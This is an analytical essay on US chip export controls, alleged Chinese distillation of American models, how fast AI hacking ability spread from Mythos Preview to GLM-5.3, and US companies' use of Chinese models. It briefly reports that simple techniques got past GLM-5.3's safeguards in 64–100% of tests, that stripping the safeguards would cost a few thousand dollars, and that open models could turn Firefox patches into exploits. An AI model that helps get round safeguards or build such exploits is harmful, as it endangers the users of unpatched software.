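*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined how software developers reacted to US restrictions by counting how often people copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around the dates of major American policy decisions. The number of copies rose by about 14 a week for every 100 projects associated with China, compared with about one for every 100 associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that most directly limited computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese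 researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

This is decent evidence that Chinese developers responded to the controls, or at least that something pushed them towards open models at the same time. It doesn't show that the controls were the cause, because Chinese companies were releasing better open models in those years with their government's encouragement. Jin and colleagues also measured activity, and a developer who copies more code isn't necessarily progressing faster or slower.

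*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) compares chips directly, using the specifications of Nvidia's products to estimate the performance gaps that denying exports might create. Among the chips in the licensing debate, Nvidia's B200 has about 15 times the TPP of the H20 but only 2.3 times that of the H200, so the January 2026 rule greatly reduced the disadvantage of a Chinese buyer who could actually get a licensed chip. Such comparisons assume that everyone obeys the rules, and they ignore how well engineers use the chips they have.

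The controls could also hurt American companies by reducing the revenue they have for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. This is evidence against the industry's warnings, although two years of controls is a short time to detect damage to long research projects.

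The same paper cites a Brookings argument that scarcity may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. This probably explains some of DeepSeek's success. But an efficient training method is worth more to a company with more chips, and DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them too. Scarcity would have to produce very large gains to make up for the missing chips.

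On balance, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who are short of chips and attribute some of their models' weaknesses to the shortage. This evidence doesn't show how many months they have lost, so figures from either side of the debate are guesses.

### How much distillation explains

American officials offer distillation as another explanation for the small gap. The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a report in which their Republican chairmen said Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

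In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute is mainly about how much it has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

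Moonshot's reply is more technical. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, its summer model, to its own design changes. These include a new way to adjust the weights during training and a form of attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another, that needs less computation. Distillation would not have produced those designs, but a developer can invent a better design and still train the model on a competitor's answers, so the reply doesn't rule out distillation.

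The timing of releases is just as ambiguous. 佘 describes a lull of more than two months in major Chinese releases after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which led some observers to conclude that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. 佘 treats Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared in late October, as a counterexample, but Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the defences improved. The lull also wasn't complete, since Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

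Anthropic gave a sense of the scale in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be:

16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. Distilled answers could therefore have supplied only a small part of such a model's training data. They may still matter a great deal, because developers use them late in training to teach a model to reason through problems or use software tools, and good examples of that are scarce. Comparing a model trained with the answers to the same model trained without them would settle the argument, but nobody outside these companies has done so.

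Chip controls don't prevent distillation, and the June order against Fable 5 interrupted it for only 18 days, on one product. Restricting a model to vetted customers works better because it keeps other developers from collecting the answers they would copy. But rivals can still develop the same ability in other ways, as the spread of hacking ability in 2026 suggests.

### How long a head start lasts

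Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on software flaws by itself. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants to justify its caution, but they also cite a September 17 assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

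Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so suppliers generally need a licence to send it products covered by the EAR. It still built the model, and unless it got unauthorised access to Mythos, it did so without copying that restricted model's answers.

The House chairmen concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in hacking. That conclusion seems too broad, because Lee and Barry still measured a gap of six to seven months just over two weeks after the Anthropic paper. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is especially good at writing exploits but weaker at other parts of hacking.

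Z.ai also tried a head start, giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). About five weeks later, CAISI was describing it as an open-weight model, so Z.ai no longer controlled who could use it. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the House chairmen estimated that removing the safeguards altogether would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

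So the defenders' head start lasted about five months. Uren argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. That was much closer to true by autumn, but it was premature in June, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

#### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during those months. That is a benefit, but the count doesn't measure how many systems became safe.

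Repairs can even help attackers for a while. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so a repair may be visible before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, with attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who find thousands of flaws therefore also need to deliver the repairs faster.

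The time wasn't enough to repair everything important, and serious flaws were still turning up six months after Glasswing began. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that security staff struggled to handle. Lambert saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were now repairing software.

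Attackers don't need the best model. The House chairmen say someone used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The DeepSeek model was clearly weaker, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

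These figures make the government's short delays look less important. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol for 13 days, less than a tenth of the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Defenders got most of their time from the safeguards on closed models and from the months that open-weight developers needed to catch up. A restriction can be worth having if defenders use the time for the most urgent repairs, but it can't keep an ability from attackers for years.

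### Whether customers move to rivals

The House chairmen's report has the most detailed evidence that American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

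The chairmen warn of dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but it could switch to other models for most of its other uses almost immediately. The investigation covered three companies that the committees chose because they used Chinese models, so it can't show how common such use is.

The evidence also doesn't show that government restrictions caused US companies to switch to Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation started in April 2026, two months before Commerce restricted Fable 5. The companies had other reasons to switch. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists those given in the report: Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and effective.

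The savings depend on which models are compared. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot charges half as much for its model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers who only want a cheap API can therefore get one from an American company. Unlike a cheap API, open weights also let a company adapt a model to its own data and run it on its own servers.

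#### Downloads and usage

Broader data also show that use of Chinese models was growing before June 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had about 17% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the previous year, slightly more than American models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, reported that the share of its traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

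Neither figure measures market share. One company's automated systems may download a model thousands of times, while another company may download it once and serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and can switch easily, so they probably adopt new ones sooner than a bank would.

Spending figures also miss much of the use of Chinese models, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the developers nothing. Patents understate it too. Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in US patents, even though researchers at American companies refer to them in their papers. Companies may prefer not to name a Chinese model where lawyers and government customers will see it.

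There is very little evidence for the months after June. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in August that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A single figure can't show whether usage changed, and Fireworks also runs American models.

No known published study has measured whether the June order made customers leave American developers. A good study would compare companies that relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that didn't, before and after June 12. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so a customer who switched that month may have wanted a better or cheaper model. The order also lasted only 18 days, less time than many large companies need to approve a new supplier.

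A slower shift to open models is more plausible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive tasks, mainly for economic reasons. Fear of another shutdown would add to those reasons, because no government can switch off a copy that a company already has on its own servers.

That protection comes from the open weights, not the model's Chinese origin. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House chairmen. Since December 1, customers who want to avoid both governments' restrictions have been able to download Amazon's Ergo, though it is about three months behind Kimi.
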